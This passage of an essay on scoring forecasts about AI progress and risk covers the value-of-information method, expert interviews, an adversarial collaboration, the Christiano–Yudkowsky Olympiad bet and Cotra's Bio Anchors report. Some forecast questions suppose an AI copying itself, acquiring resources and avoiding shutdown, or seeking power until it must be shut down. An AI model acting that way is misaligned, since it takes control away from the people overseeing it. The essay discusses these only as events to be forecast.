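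Averaging those two results requires a single probability for the crux, but Ana and Ben may disagree about that probability, so the method uses the geometric mean of their odds. If Ana says 80% (4:1) and Ben says 20% (1:4), the compromise is 1:1, or 50%. VOD is their present disagreement minus their average disagreement after the answer. Dividing VOD by the present disagreement expresses it as a percentage of its maximum. If VOD is negative, they should expect to end up further apart.

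Suppose Ana and Ben find a third question, whether AI will double the pace of AI research by 2030. Ana gives it 80%, and her forecast for 2040 would become 70% after a yes and 20% after a no. Ben gives it 20%, and his forecast for 2040 would become 30% after a yes and 5% after a no.

| Question | Chance of yes (Ana, Ben) | Expected evidence, if Ana's model is right | VOI, share of maximum (Ana, Ben) | VOD, share of maximum |
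|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI runs most experiments at a laboratory | 80%, 20% | 1.2 bits | 0%, 0% | 0% |
| Chip supply halves | 20%, 20% | 0 bits | 13%, 4% | −8% |
| AI doubles the pace of AI research | 80%, 20% | 1.2 bits | 13%, 14% | 65% |

The negative figure for the chip question follows from a general rule. Each person's present forecast is the average of the forecasts they would hold after a yes and after a no, weighted by the probability they give each answer. If Ana and Ben give the answers the same probabilities, the expected gap between their forecasts after the answer is at least as large as the gap now. The same holds when the gap is measured by divergence instead of percentage points, because the divergence formula is convex. So two people can expect an answer to narrow the gap between them only if they disagree about how likely it is and at least one of them would change their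 forecast because of it.

### Interviewing experts to find better questions

McCaslin and colleagues wanted to know whether experts could produce questions with a higher VOI than those already on forecasting websites. They interviewed three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk for about an hour each. Each interviewee estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would substantially change that estimate. Most worked through three dates, by default 2030, 2050 and 2070. The result was a conditional tree, a diagram that branches on whether each event happens and shows the updated risk along each path.

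A team of question writers turned the interviews into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters, who on average put the probability of extinction at 0.25%, rated the questions. They first spent about a minute on each, then about 20 minutes on each of a short list. For comparison, they also rated ten of the most popular AI questions on the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold.

Nine of the 13 interview questions in the comparison had a higher VOI than every popular question. The interview questions due to resolve by 2030 averaged 1.2% of the maximum VOI, nine times the average for the popular ones (p = .025; chance alone would produce so large a difference about one time in 40). For questions resolving between 2050 and 2070, the ratio was eleven, but the evidence for a real difference was weaker (p = .10). Popular questions about AI-made films and language models playing chess scored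 0.00%.

The advantage is less surprising given that only the interviewers, not the websites, were looking for informative questions. It also depends heavily on a few answers. The best 2030 question was whether AI systems would be shutting large numbers of people out of things such as bank accounts, elections or the internet. It averaged 3.6% of the maximum because one rater's answers implied 25%. That rater gave the event a 0.5% chance but would have raised their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. Without this rating, the question's average falls to about 0.5%, and the interview questions' advantage falls from ninefold to roughly sixfold.

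The ratings were also unstable. For the 2030 questions, the VOIs implied by the one-minute and 20-minute answers had a correlation of 0.03 (95% confidence interval −0.25 to 0.31). One question asked whether revenue from deep learning would double every two years until 2030. Every rater's one-minute answers gave it a VOI of zero, but two months later it ranked second among the 2030 questions.

Part of the change may reflect more careful thought, events in between, or the revised wording of some questions. Ratings of the later-dated questions were more consistent, with a correlation of 0.99 between rounds, though much of that came from one question with an extreme rating both times. Still, if a person's careful rating of a 2030 question bears almost no relation to their hasty one, a third rating might differ again. The study gives reasonable evidence that interviews can find better questions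 as a group, but little reason to trust how it ranks individual 2030 questions.

### Eight weeks of argument

Rosenberg and colleagues asked people who disagreed about AI risk to look for cruxes together. In April and May 2023 they recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were worried about the risk, mostly AI safety researchers and others who knew the field well. The larger question was whether, by 2100, AI would cause an existential catastrophe, which they defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

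Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. They argued on a private forum and held one-to-one video calls in which each had to summarise the other's position. They and the researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The researchers chose 33 of these for quick forecasts, and then a few for forecasts that took about an hour each.

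The median sceptic's forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median worried participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Six of the worried group lowered their forecasts, but three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously, a development outside the project. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed account in *Risk Analysis*, concludes that neither group changed its long-term estimates. Misunderstanding does not seem to explain this, since each side's summary of the other's arguments closely matched what the other side had written.

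The best shared crux with a near-term answer was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find before 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Sceptics would worry more if this happened, because they distrusted theoretical arguments and wanted a demonstration. The worried group would worry less if it didn't, because AI would have progressed for several years without developing these abilities. For the median pair of opponents, the answer should narrow the gap by about 5% on average, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48.

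Most of the other strong cruxes mattered to one side only. The worried group cared about progress in alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The sceptics cared about lethal technologies and about AI systems caught seeking power in harmful ways. Near-term economic effects and many measures of AI ability dominate public argument about AI but were weak cruxes for both groups. One of the most informative questions for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. Peers' opinions may be a sensible way to forecast one's own, but they don't help a grader work out which events would favour which model.

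In other fields, researchers who complete such collaborations often change their views, at least in part. Isch, Clark and Tetlock (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, surveyed and interviewed 29 scholars who had taken part in one. About 34% reported that somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% said it was complicated. Those scholars could usually design a study together and look at the results, whereas the participants in the AI project had to argue about results that would not arrive until 2030 or later.

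### If the models part only after 2030

Suppose Ana and Ben gave the same joint forecast for everything that could happen before 2031. The expected evidence from every near-term question would then be zero, however well the question was written.

Much of the disagreement between the two groups in the adversarial collaboration seems to have been about timing. Both thought it very likely that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental tasks by 2100, with the median sceptic giving 90% and the median worried participant 88%. When the researchers asked about a range of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the medians were 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the worried group. But when asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median worried participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450.

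The experts who rated questions for *Conditional Trees* also expected to learn most after 2030. For them, questions resolving by 2030 averaged 0.63% of the maximum VOI, and questions resolving between 2050 and 2070 averaged 5.9%. The question with the highest VOI, at nearly 15%, was whether the world would still lack an AGI with good evidence of alignment in 2070. Only four to six experts rated each question, but removing any one expert or question did not eliminate the difference between the two periods. The superforecasters saw little difference, with averages of 1.2% and 1.5%.

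The lack of near-term cruxes may have a less flattering explanation. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, describe an earlier tournament in which people strongly worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. The researchers suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm their views when the results were less likely to embarrass them. On this account, the models might well give different forecasts for the years before 2030 if their holders worked out what the models imply.

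The right response depends on which explanation is correct. If the models make the same predictions until 2030, observers can only wait. If their proponents have never worked out what the models imply for the near term, a grader can press them for probability distributions now, as Christiano and Yudkowsky's conversations suggest. Rosenberg and colleagues add that their project may have missed the best questions.

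Economic growth and test scores may still separate models of progress. The larger question in both studies was catastrophe, and forecasts of catastrophe depend on much besides the pace of AI, such as how often AI systems develop dangerous goals and how hard it would be to kill everyone. Two people could agree on every date in *AI 2027* and still put the risk at 1% and 50%. Revenue from AI would be a useless crux for them, but it could be a good one for Christiano on one side and Narayanan and Kapoor on the other, who disagree about how quickly AI will transform the economy. Anyone choosing questions therefore has to name the larger question first.

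Several answers together can change a forecast more than any one of them. McCaslin and colleagues asked seven of their superforecasters about all 16 combinations of answers to four questions, two resolving by 2030 and two by 2050. The events were AI shutting people out of public life, experts judging extinction-level pathogens to be feasible and cheap, AI causing over a million deaths without an effective response, and developers having to shut down a power-seeking AI. The group's average estimate of extinction risk would be 10.7 times its current level if all four happened and 0.3 times that level if none did. Rosenberg and colleagues did not ask about combinations, so their figure of 5% covers only one crux, not everything the two sides could learn by 2030.

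Forecasters also need to record whether an answer would raise or lower their forecast, because the direction is not always obvious. In *Conditional Trees*, experts thought extinction 1.9 times as likely if AI had shut people out of public life by 2030. In the adversarial collaboration, the worried group thought catastrophe less likely if AI had caused a series of increasingly deadly accidents. Many of the same people took part in both studies. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary of *Conditional Trees* (2024), Avital Morris, who co-wrote both studies, suggested that accidents might frighten governments into acting, while experts might not expect society to respond well to a loss of control over public services. The small samples could also explain the difference.

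A question's value of information (VOI) is itself a forecast, because it depends on what people say they will believe after seeing the answer. McCaslin and colleagues propose asking participants again once the 2030 questions resolve, to see whether their beliefs changed as much as they had predicted. Suppose someone said in 2023 that a reassuring result would lower their probability from 25% to 6%, but they still say 20% after getting it. They may have good reasons, but the crux changed their view much less than they had said it would, and others should discount that person's remaining cruxes.

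## Scoring one resolved prediction: the Mathematical Olympiad bet

Paul Christiano's bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) has a clear result, and Christiano wrote down in advance how that result would change his views. Others can therefore score the forecasts and work out how much the score should matter.

The IMO is an annual contest for the best school mathematicians. Contestants have four and a half hours to solve three problems on each of two days, and each problem is worth seven points. About 8% of contestants win gold.

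### The forecasts and their score

Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) gives two forecasts of whether an AI built before the International Mathematical Olympiad would win gold, under the contest's time limits, in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano gave this 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%. Christiano invited Yudkowsky to name a higher figure and emailed him about it, then treated his forecast as exactly 16%.

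| Outcome | Christiano | Yudkowsky | Christiano's log score | Yudkowsky's log score | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI wins gold | 8% | 16% | −3.64 | −2.64 | 1 bit for Yudkowsky |
| AI does not win gold | 92% | 84% | −0.12 | −0.25 | 0.13 bits for Christiano |

The payoffs are lopsided because both men thought AI would probably fail. The expected evidence from the bet was only 0.05 bits if Yudkowsky's forecast was right and 0.04 if Christiano's was, so they would have needed about 20 independent bets of this kind to expect a single bit. If Yudkowsky had raised his forecast to 30%, he would have gained 1.9 bits from a gold and lost 0.39 from a failure. Christiano wanted him to consider a higher figure because it would have given Christiano more credit if AI failed.

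Neither man forecast the event well. A forecast of 50% would have scored −1, higher than either man's score in the table. One commenter on Christiano's post gave 30%, which scores 0.9 bits higher than Yudkowsky's forecast.

### The 2025 contest

In July 2025 Google DeepMind announced that an advanced version of its Gemini Deep Think model had solved five of the six Olympiad problems perfectly, scoring 35 points out of 42, just enough for gold. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that the model read the official problems in ordinary language and finished within the contest's time limit. A year earlier, DeepMind's systems had reached silver-medal standard, but they needed experts to translate the problems and two to three days of computing. OpenAI announced that its own experimental model had solved the same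 five problems.

Christiano had already published his terms for conceding, in a comment on a Manifold prediction market about the bet. He would allow no partial credit. Developers had to choose their system before seeing the problems, and they could not make a hundred full attempts and report the best one. He would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible.

That last term proved useful, because people disagreed about how official the grading was. The IMO's president confirmed DeepMind's score, but Luong and Lockhart note that the organisers checked the answers but not the system that produced them. In *a brief perspective from an imo coordinator*, one of the contest's graders complains that company representatives walked around the closing party with laptops, asking for scripts to be marked on the spot. Graders mark students' scripts more slowly, consulting team leaders and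 one another. This didn't matter under Christiano's terms. He confirmed the result, and the market resolved to yes.

Yudkowsky's score depends on which deadline he meant. He had spoken of the technical capability existing by the end of 2025, which might have let a company attempt the July paper in December. Christiano thought he would have given that looser version about 10%. If Yudkowsky meant his 16% for it, the fair comparison is between 16% and 10%, and he gets 0.68 bits for the gold instead of 1. AI met the stricter terms, so the bet resolved the same way under either version.

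### What the medal showed about AI

The research group Epoch AI argues in *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) that the medal revealed little new ability, based partly on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. Chen rated the five problems that AI solved 5, 15, 15, 20 and 25. He rated the sixth 50, a level he calls "brutal" and has given to only two other IMO problems since 2000. A normal IMO has two easy, two medium and two hard problems.

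AI systems had already solved harder problems than those five. In May 2025 Google reported that Deep Think had solved a US national olympiad problem rated 30, and in 2024 its specialised system AlphaProof had solved a problem rated 40. The 2025 Olympiad therefore had five problems within AI's known range and one far beyond it. Epoch AI considers reliability the real advance. The models could submit only one answer to each problem, and they produced five proofs without logical gaps.

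The argument is persuasive about what AI could do at its best, but the result was still better than Epoch AI had expected. Before the contest, Epoch AI gave a 60% chance that at least one general-purpose language model would solve three problems, but only a 5% chance that one would either find a creative solution or solve problem 3 or problem 6, which are normally the hardest. Two language models then solved problem 3. Read literally, the 5% forecast earns a log score of −4.3. Epoch AI can fairly answer that problem 3 was unusually easy in 2025, but this is also a reason to interpret the medal cautiously, since the forecast's score and the medal both depend on which problems the organisers set.

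In three of the ten years before 2025, four complete solutions were enough for gold, and in the other seven it took five. An AI that can solve everything except the hard problems would solve four on a normal paper and usually miss gold, but in 2025 it would solve five and win gold. Some of Yudkowsky's bit is therefore due to the choice of problems that year.

### What Christiano said he would learn

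Christiano wrote in 2022 that a gold would raise his probability of transformative AI (AI with an effect at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's) by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, because it would be direct evidence that powerful AI was possible sooner than he had thought. He would also raise his probability of a hard (abrupt) takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%, because a gold would suggest that engineering effort and social factors limit progress more than the smooth growth of AI models does.

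In odds, the first change is from 1:3 to 2:3, which is one bit. The second is from 3:7 to 1:1, or 1.2 bits. Together with his 8% forecast, these figures imply that he thought a gold was about 13% likely if takeoff would be hard and 6% likely if it wouldn't. Four years without a gold should have lowered his 30% estimate only to 28%, and his 25% estimate only to 24%. The bet's value of information for Christiano himself was therefore about 1% of the maximum on either question.

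He also promised a smaller change in the same direction if AI won gold in only some of the four years and could not solve the hardest problems, which is what happened. The figures of 40% and 50% are therefore upper limits on what he committed to. He put no number on the smaller change, so an onlooker can check its direction but not its size. He had said that a silver would change nothing, so DeepMind's 2024 result did not count.

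Christiano called the bet "mostly just a brute test of a particular intuition" about a field in which he had never worked. He thought it would reveal little about the nature of intelligence, because he and Yudkowsky were both hopeful about similar methods for proving theorems. It also would not test whether trend lines can be extended, since there was hardly any trend to extend. Nor would it test his expectations of smooth progress in crowded fields and of heavy investment, before takeoff, in work that matters to the economy, because few people had invested in theorem proving and it had little economic importance.

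Those expectations about crowded fields and investment are central to Christiano's disagreement with Yudkowsky, so it seems odd that a gold should move him 1.2 bits towards a hard takeoff. This may be partly because he thought he had a right to be surprised by a gold. If he was wrong about that, he wrote, it would be general evidence that his error bars were too narrow. Someone who learns that their error bars are too narrow should give more weight to outcomes they had thought unlikely, which for Christiano included a hard takeoff. But this correction to his confidence would apply whether or not Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting a hard takeoff were any good.

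### How much credit one bit deserves

Christiano's post originally said that an onlooker who had given the two men equal weight as forecasters should give Yudkowsky twice Christiano's weight if AI won gold, and Christiano 1.1 times Yudkowsky's if it failed. This applies Bayes' theorem to people instead of models.

A commenter thought this far too strong, given how little effort either man had put into the question, and suggested factors closer to 1.05 and 1.005. Christiano moved the passage to a footnote and agreed that doubling was unreasonable as advice. He said that onlookers have other evidence about the two men, and that it isn't independent of this bet. More importantly, the bet compared a few hours of his thinking with a few hours of Yudkowsky's, while people care about whose model is right.

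A small calculation shows how the doubling can shrink to almost nothing. Suppose an onlooker thinks there is a 10% chance that the two forecasts follow from the two models, and that otherwise both models, if worked out properly, would give a gold the same 12%. A gold then has a probability of 12.4% on Yudkowsky's model and 11.6% on Christiano's, a ratio of 1.07. If AI doesn't win gold, the ratio is 1.01 in Christiano's favour. These ratios are close to the commenter's figures.

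Someone else later argued the opposite, that Yudkowsky had earned 2.8 bits, because he had in effect bought at 12%, midway between the two forecasts, and could now sell at 84%, for a sevenfold gain. The same person soon withdrew the claim, because the gain applies only to whatever Yudkowsky staked. A forecaster who gives an event a 16% chance would be foolish to stake everything on it, since he would expect to lose it all 84% of the time.

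The Kelly criterion gives the stake that makes a bettor's money grow fastest in the long run. Suppose each man starts with 1,000 points and they trade at 12%. Yudkowsky should stake 45 points on a gold, and Christiano should stake 333 against it. When AI wins gold, Yudkowsky has 1,333 points and Christiano has 667, a ratio of two to one, which is again one bit.

### Two quick guesses

The history of the forecasts supports the commenter who wanted a small update. Christiano first thought in 2021 that a gold by 2025 was out of the question, then said less than 4%. After going through ten years of past papers, he found that four solutions were enough for gold more often than he had remembered, and he settled on 8%. Yudkowsky got his figure by doubling the 8% that Metaculus forecasters gave at the time.

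If Christiano had not read the past papers and had stayed at 4%, the gold would have earned Yudkowsky two bits instead of one. Yet Christiano's model of progress was the same before and after he read them. He made this point himself in 2025, saying that he had changed his forecast within a week without seeing any progress in AI, so the change was "not really about AI forecasting". He attributed his early error to a habit of overestimating how hard tasks in one's own field are (he had competed at the IMO in 2008).

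He also blamed how they had chosen the question. Yudkowsky had picked the forecast he most disagreed with. When two people compare many forecasts and bet on the one with the widest gap, they tend to find a question on which one of them has made a mistake that may be unrelated to either model of progress.

Christiano wrote that public progress in mathematics over the four years had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected, and that he considered this more important than the bias in his estimate. He had thought that if an AI won gold, it would most likely be a traditional theorem-proving program in a year when 28 points or fewer were enough. Instead, general language models reached the gold threshold in 2025, when it was 35 points.

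Another difficulty is that a 16% forecast was not specific to Yudkowsky's views. A commenter who took his side for different reasons believed that most people working in deep learning would have gone higher. Christiano thought academics in AI might mostly agree with him, but admitted that the possibility that the commenter was right made him uneasy about the bet. If researchers who reject Yudkowsky's account of takeoff would have given a gold 30%, the result favours their models over his by almost as much as it favours his over Christiano's.

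### The hardest problem

Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at one of the same four contests. He defined the hardest problem in advance as problem 6, with two exceptions. It would be problem 3 if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra.

In the official *IMO 2025 Problems*, problem 3 is about functions on the positive integers, and Epoch AI classes it as number theory. Problem 6 is a combinatorics problem that asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles that will cover a grid while leaving one square uncovered in every row and column. Neither exception applies, so problem 6 counts as the hardest. Google's and OpenAI's models both failed to solve it.

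The exceptions mattered in 2024. Problem 6 was algebra that year and problem 3 was combinatorics, so Christiano's rule made problem 3 the hardest. AlphaProof solved problem 6 but not problem 3.

This forecast was closer to what Christiano believed than the one about gold. He had explained in 2022 that the hardest problems, especially the ad hoc ones, seemed very hard for machines, while winning gold depended heavily on which problems happened to be on the exam. A tiling puzzle is a good example of such an ad hoc problem. But Yudkowsky never gave a probability for the hardest problem, so there is no likelihood ratio to calculate. Even if Yudkowsky had said 12%, Christiano would have gained only 0.13 bits.

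In the 2021 exchange, Christiano also suggested a side bet that would have helped his score more, on whether an AI that won gold would solve all six problems. He gave this about 20% and guessed that Yudkowsky might give it 50%. If Yudkowsky had agreed to that figure, Christiano would have gained 0.68 bits when the AI solved five of the six problems, cutting Yudkowsky's overall lead to 0.32 bits. Yudkowsky did not adopt the 50% figure, so he can't be scored on it.

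AI can now get full marks on most or all Olympiad problems, as Bradford (2026) argues in *What Does AI Do for Olympiad Students?*, but Christiano's forecast covered only contests up to 2025. AI's other mathematical results from 2026, such as those in the 372 papers Aaronson discusses in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), don't count toward either forecaster's score unless he registered a probability for them beforehand.

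## Weighing a hit against the misses the same model implied

The Olympiad gold gave Yudkowsky a one-bit advantage over Christiano. But a model of progress implies forecasts about many events, and a grader who stops after one of them may stop when the model happens to look good. A fair grader compares the models on their joint forecasts for everything that has resolved. Each model's score is the product of the probabilities it gave to the actual outcomes, each conditional on the earlier ones.

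### One hit and two misses

Suppose again that Ana's model gave a milestone a 60% chance and Ben's gave it 30%. The milestone happened, which earned Ana's model one bit. Her model also implied that two other milestones would then each have a 70% chance of happening within two years, while Ben's gave each of them 30%. Two years later, neither has happened.

If the two later milestones are independent, Ana's model gave this result a probability of 30% × 30%, or 9%, and Ben's gave it 70% × 70%, or 49%. This result favours Ben's model by 2.4 bits, leaving Ana's about 1.4 bits behind overall. Someone who started at even odds should now favour Ben's model by about 2.7 to 1.

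Independence is often a poor assumption, though. Suppose the two later milestones are AI systems doing most of the bookkeeping in large companies and most of the drafting in law firms. Both need AI agents that can work for days without going wrong, so they will probably happen together or not at all. Ana can still give each milestone 70% while giving 25% to neither happening, and Ben can give each 30% while giving 60% to neither. The two misses then favor Ben's model by 1.3 bits, leaving Ana's only about 0.3 bits behind overall.

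| Later milestones | Independent: Ana, Ben | Ana's total, with the first hit | Shared cause: Ana, Ben | Ana's total, with the first hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both happen | 49%, 9% | +3.4 bits | 65%, 20% | +2.7 bits |
| Exactly one happens | 42%, 42% | +1.0 bits | 10%, 20% | 0 bits |
| Neither happens | 9%, 49% | −1.4 bits | 25%, 60% | −0.3 bits |

The difference comes from the second miss. Ana's model loses 1.2 bits on the first miss whether the milestones are independent or share a cause. If they are independent, it loses another 1.2 bits on the second. If they share a cause, it loses almost nothing on the second, because both models give that miss a high probability once the first has happened (83% for Ana's, 86% for Ben's).

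Ana can't invoke the shared cause only after things have gone badly. Her claim that the two milestones share a cause is itself a forecast, so the grader needs it in writing before either one resolves. If she states it in advance, she gains less when both milestones happen, and she loses her first bit entirely when only one does, because she had said they would go together. The grader can get this forecast with one extra question, asking how likely the second milestone is to fail if the first one does.

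Long lists are harder because ten yes-or-no milestones have 1,024 possible combinations, and nobody will put a considered probability on each. Ana could instead forecast in stages, giving new probabilities for the remaining milestones whenever one resolves. Her log scores would still add up correctly. But she may also have changed her mind about AI in the meantime, in which case the total measures Ana's forecasting, including her revisions, rather than the model she started with.

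### Dates that nobody can check yet

A forecast of when AGI will arrive can be scored the same way, as a series of forecasts about whether it will arrive in each period if it hasn't already. Suppose a fast model gave AGI a 15% chance of arriving by the end of 2025, 40% of arriving between 2026 and 2035, and 45% of arriving later or never, while a slow model gave 2%, 10% and 88%.

The fast model gave an 85% probability to 2025 ending without AGI and the slow model gave 98%, so the slow model gained 0.2 bits on the fast model when that happened. If AGI arrives by the end of 2035, the fast model will finish 2 bits ahead, because it gave four times as much probability to AGI arriving from 2026 to 2035. Otherwise, the slow model will finish about 1 bit ahead.

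Both final figures already include the 0.2 bits. Given that AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025, the fast model's chance for the next ten years rises from 40% to 47%, while the slow model's stays close to 10%. Arrival in those ten years then favors the fast model by 2.2 bits, and subtracting the earlier 0.2 leaves 2 bits. A grader who starts from the original 40% and 10% and then subtracts 0.2 counts the same miss against the fast model twice.

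If each model spreads its probability evenly over the ten years, the slow model's lead grows to 0.26 bits by the end of 2026 and 0.5 bits by the end of 2030. The slow model will lead until AGI arrives, even if the fast model is right, so being ahead means little by itself. The strength of the evidence depends on the size of the lead, which is small.

For the same reason, a forecaster whose median date passes without the event has not lost much. In *AI Timelines*, a written discussion, three researchers gave medians for when AI could automate 99% of today's fully remote jobs. Daniel Kokotajlo said 4 years, Cotra 13, and Ege Erdil 40. Kokotajlo therefore gave a 50% chance that four years would pass without it. Neither rival can have given that outcome more than 100%, so if it happens, he loses at most one bit to either of them. If the event comes within the four years, Erdil could lose far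 more than one bit, depending on how little probability he put there. His median does not show that probability, but all three also drew full probability distributions, so a later grader can read it from his.

### The dispute over Cotra's 2020 report

When people began arguing about Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), nobody had a matching set of distributions to consult. Cotra, who worked for Open Philanthropy, an organisation that funds AI safety research among other causes, estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI (AI with an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution) and when somebody could afford that much. Her median date was about 2050.

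Yudkowsky brought up the report in February 2025, in the comments on *How might we safely pass the buck to AI*, a post about handing safety research over to AI systems. He doubted that people could train an AI to have better judgement than their own. As an example, he imagined Open Philanthropy trying to build an AI that would say honestly whether the organization's "doctrine of 'AGI in 2050'" was groundless and a product of social conformity.

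Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI alignment non-profit, replied that Yudkowsky was overstating how much credit he could claim against the report. (Shlegeris mentioned that he was a friend of Cotra's.) Cotra had given about 15% to AGI before 2036, with little of it in the first few years, so perhaps 10% to 2025 to 2036. Shlegeris did not think many groups would have gone much higher, though some people with short timelines might have said 40%. If AGI does arrive in that period, the 40% forecast beats Cotra's by a ratio of four to one, or in his words "a couple bits". He added that some of those people had also given substantial probability to AGI by 2025, which lowers their score, and that AGI might still not arrive by 2036.

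The arithmetic is correct, and the result isn't very sensitive to the guess of 40%. A rival who had said 80% would lead Cotra by 3 bits. The deduction for past years needs more care. Suppose a rival in 2020 gave a 40% chance of AGI before 2036, with 15 points of that falling before 2025. That leaves 25% for the later years, so the rival's lead if AGI arrives then shrinks to 1.3 bits. If the 40% covered only the later years, there is nothing to deduct. If 2036 comes without AGI, Cotra, who gave that outcome 85%, will lead anyone who gave it 60% or less by at least half a bit.

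Shlegeris described a couple of bits as, roughly, "not massive", which is a matter of taste. Two bits would take an onlooker from even odds to 80% confidence in the rival, a large move for one question. His stronger argument is that nobody has gained those bits yet.

He also thought that quoting medians exaggerates disagreements about timelines. Martin Randall, a frequent commenter on the same site, wrote elsewhere that 2050 was "a median with wide error bars, not a schedule". Another commenter compared the 2050 date to a life expectancy. A 52-year-old American woman in 1990 could expect to live until about 2020, but 5% of these women would die by 2005, and nobody would read the insurer's figures as a claim that they would all die in 2020.

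The event being forecast is also ambiguous. The report's model forecast when training transformative AI would become affordable, with a probability of about 8% by 2030, 17% by 2036 and 50% by 2053. Someone must still build the system after that, so the model's implied probability of arrival by each date is somewhat lower. Cotra's personal forecast also differed from the model's, though Shlegeris recalled that the two were close at the 15th and 50th percentiles. A grader scoring "Cotra on AGI" must first choose among these forecasts.

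Cotra's later change of mind does not settle the matter early, because a revised opinion is not an outcome. She later said that her timelines were about a year or two longer than those of the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which put her at 25% by 2028 and 50% by 2031 or 2032. The 2020 model gave about 5% and 9% to 11% for those dates, so her probabilities had risen roughly fivefold. Part of the increase arises because Greenblatt was forecasting a weaker milestone than transformative AI. A grader can directly score whatever changed her mind, such as faster progress than she had assumed, so scoring the revision as well would count the same evidence twice.

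Yudkowsky returned to the subject that December in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* (2025). He said that Open Philanthropy had bad timelines and let them control its funding, and he invited people who had been there to prove him wrong. He did not accept a 10% chance of AGI by 2036 as an excuse, comparing it to a well-dressed expert on a sinking ship who concedes a 10% chance of serious flooding as early as next week. This complaint is about decisions, so log scores can't settle it. Several people replied that Open Philanthropy had aimed much of its safety funding at short timelines anyway, because its staff thought they could do more good if AGI came soon.

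In one of the replies, the writer did not find it obvious that Cotra's timelines had aged worse than Yudkowsky's. The writer read her 2050 median as implying about 2056 for an AI able to kill everyone and run the economy by itself. Yudkowsky had made an even-odds bet in 2017 that AI would kill everyone by 2030, and had guessed in December 2022 that a child conceived then might have "a fair chance" of living to see kindergarten, which suggests a median of about 2028. If those readings are right and the event comes after 2042, Cotra's median will have been closer.

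Yudkowsky answered that a person can do better by saying "I don't know" than by saying a lot of wrong things. He recalled that his position in 2021 was that neither he nor Cotra knew, that her premises were clearly false, and that if she insisted on hearing in which direction she was wrong, her timelines were too long.

A forecaster who says "I don't know" but wants credit for the result still has to be scored. Spread evenly over the 80 years from 2021 to 2100, that answer would give about 14% to the years from 2025 to 2035, against Cotra's 10%. If AGI arrived in that period, Yudkowsky would gain less than half a bit over Cotra. He presumably put more probability on early years than an even spread does, since he called her timelines too long, but he never said how much more, and his credit depends on that amount.

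### Scoring the report's parts

Cotra's report made many predictions to arrive at its date, and Scott Alexander graded them in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). The report is nicknamed "Bio Anchors" after its "biological anchors", which are estimates of the computation AGI might need, based on comparisons such as the computing capacity of a human brain or the total computation done by animal brains during evolution.

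Alexander finds that Cotra was close on how much companies would spend and how quickly computation would get cheaper. She was right that AI would keep improving fairly smoothly as developers used more computation. Her large error was in algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods reduce the computation needed for a given result. She expected efficiency to improve by about 30% a year, but it improved by about 200%. She relied mainly on one paper about image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 system halved every 16 months, a gain of 68% a year. She assumed that progress towards transformative AI would be slower. She also wrote that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

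The error had large consequences because it compounds. Alexander reports that Cotra's model and Tom Davidson's 2023 update of it had effective computation (computation adjusted for better algorithms) growing 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold. A trillionfold increase takes about 22 years at the first rate and about 12 at the second. With the corrected inputs, Davidson's version gives a date of 2030.

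The report's misses on slow algorithms and the late date are nearly the same miss, like the second failed milestone in Ana's case, since anyone who knew the first would have expected the second. The hit on spending is more independent, but how much credit it earns depends on which rival forecast the report is compared with. In the replies to *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, a commenter pointed out that the report had predicted billion-dollar training runs in 2025. Superforecasters asked in 2022 expected the largest run to cost $35 million in 2024 and only $300 million by 2050. The report gains a great deal of credit compared with them, but little or none compared with people with short timelines who also expected enormous spending.

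Nobody can calculate these gains and losses exactly. Alexander quotes Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organisation Apollo Research, who had noticed that the report treated algorithmic efficiency and the falling price of computation as single values, not distributions. A single value has no log score unless it is exactly right. If Cotra had put 10% on algorithmic gains above 150% a year, she would have lost some bits on that parameter and also given more probability to early dates.

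Whether the anchors themselves were a hit is still disputed. Alexander thinks the very high and very low ones roughly cancelled out, leaving an average close to the most plausible anchor, though he can't tell if this was good method or good luck. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that estimating the computation needed for AGI was the hard part, and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. The anchors should stay unscored until somebody trains an AGI and counts the computation it took.

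Yudkowsky's critique can also be split into parts. He argued that researchers would probably find a new approach to AI long before the 2050s, making Cotra's calculation irrelevant. Alexander credits him with getting the direction right, since current forecasts fall before 2050, but notes that no such shift had happened by early 2026. Timelines shortened because deep learning succeeded sooner.

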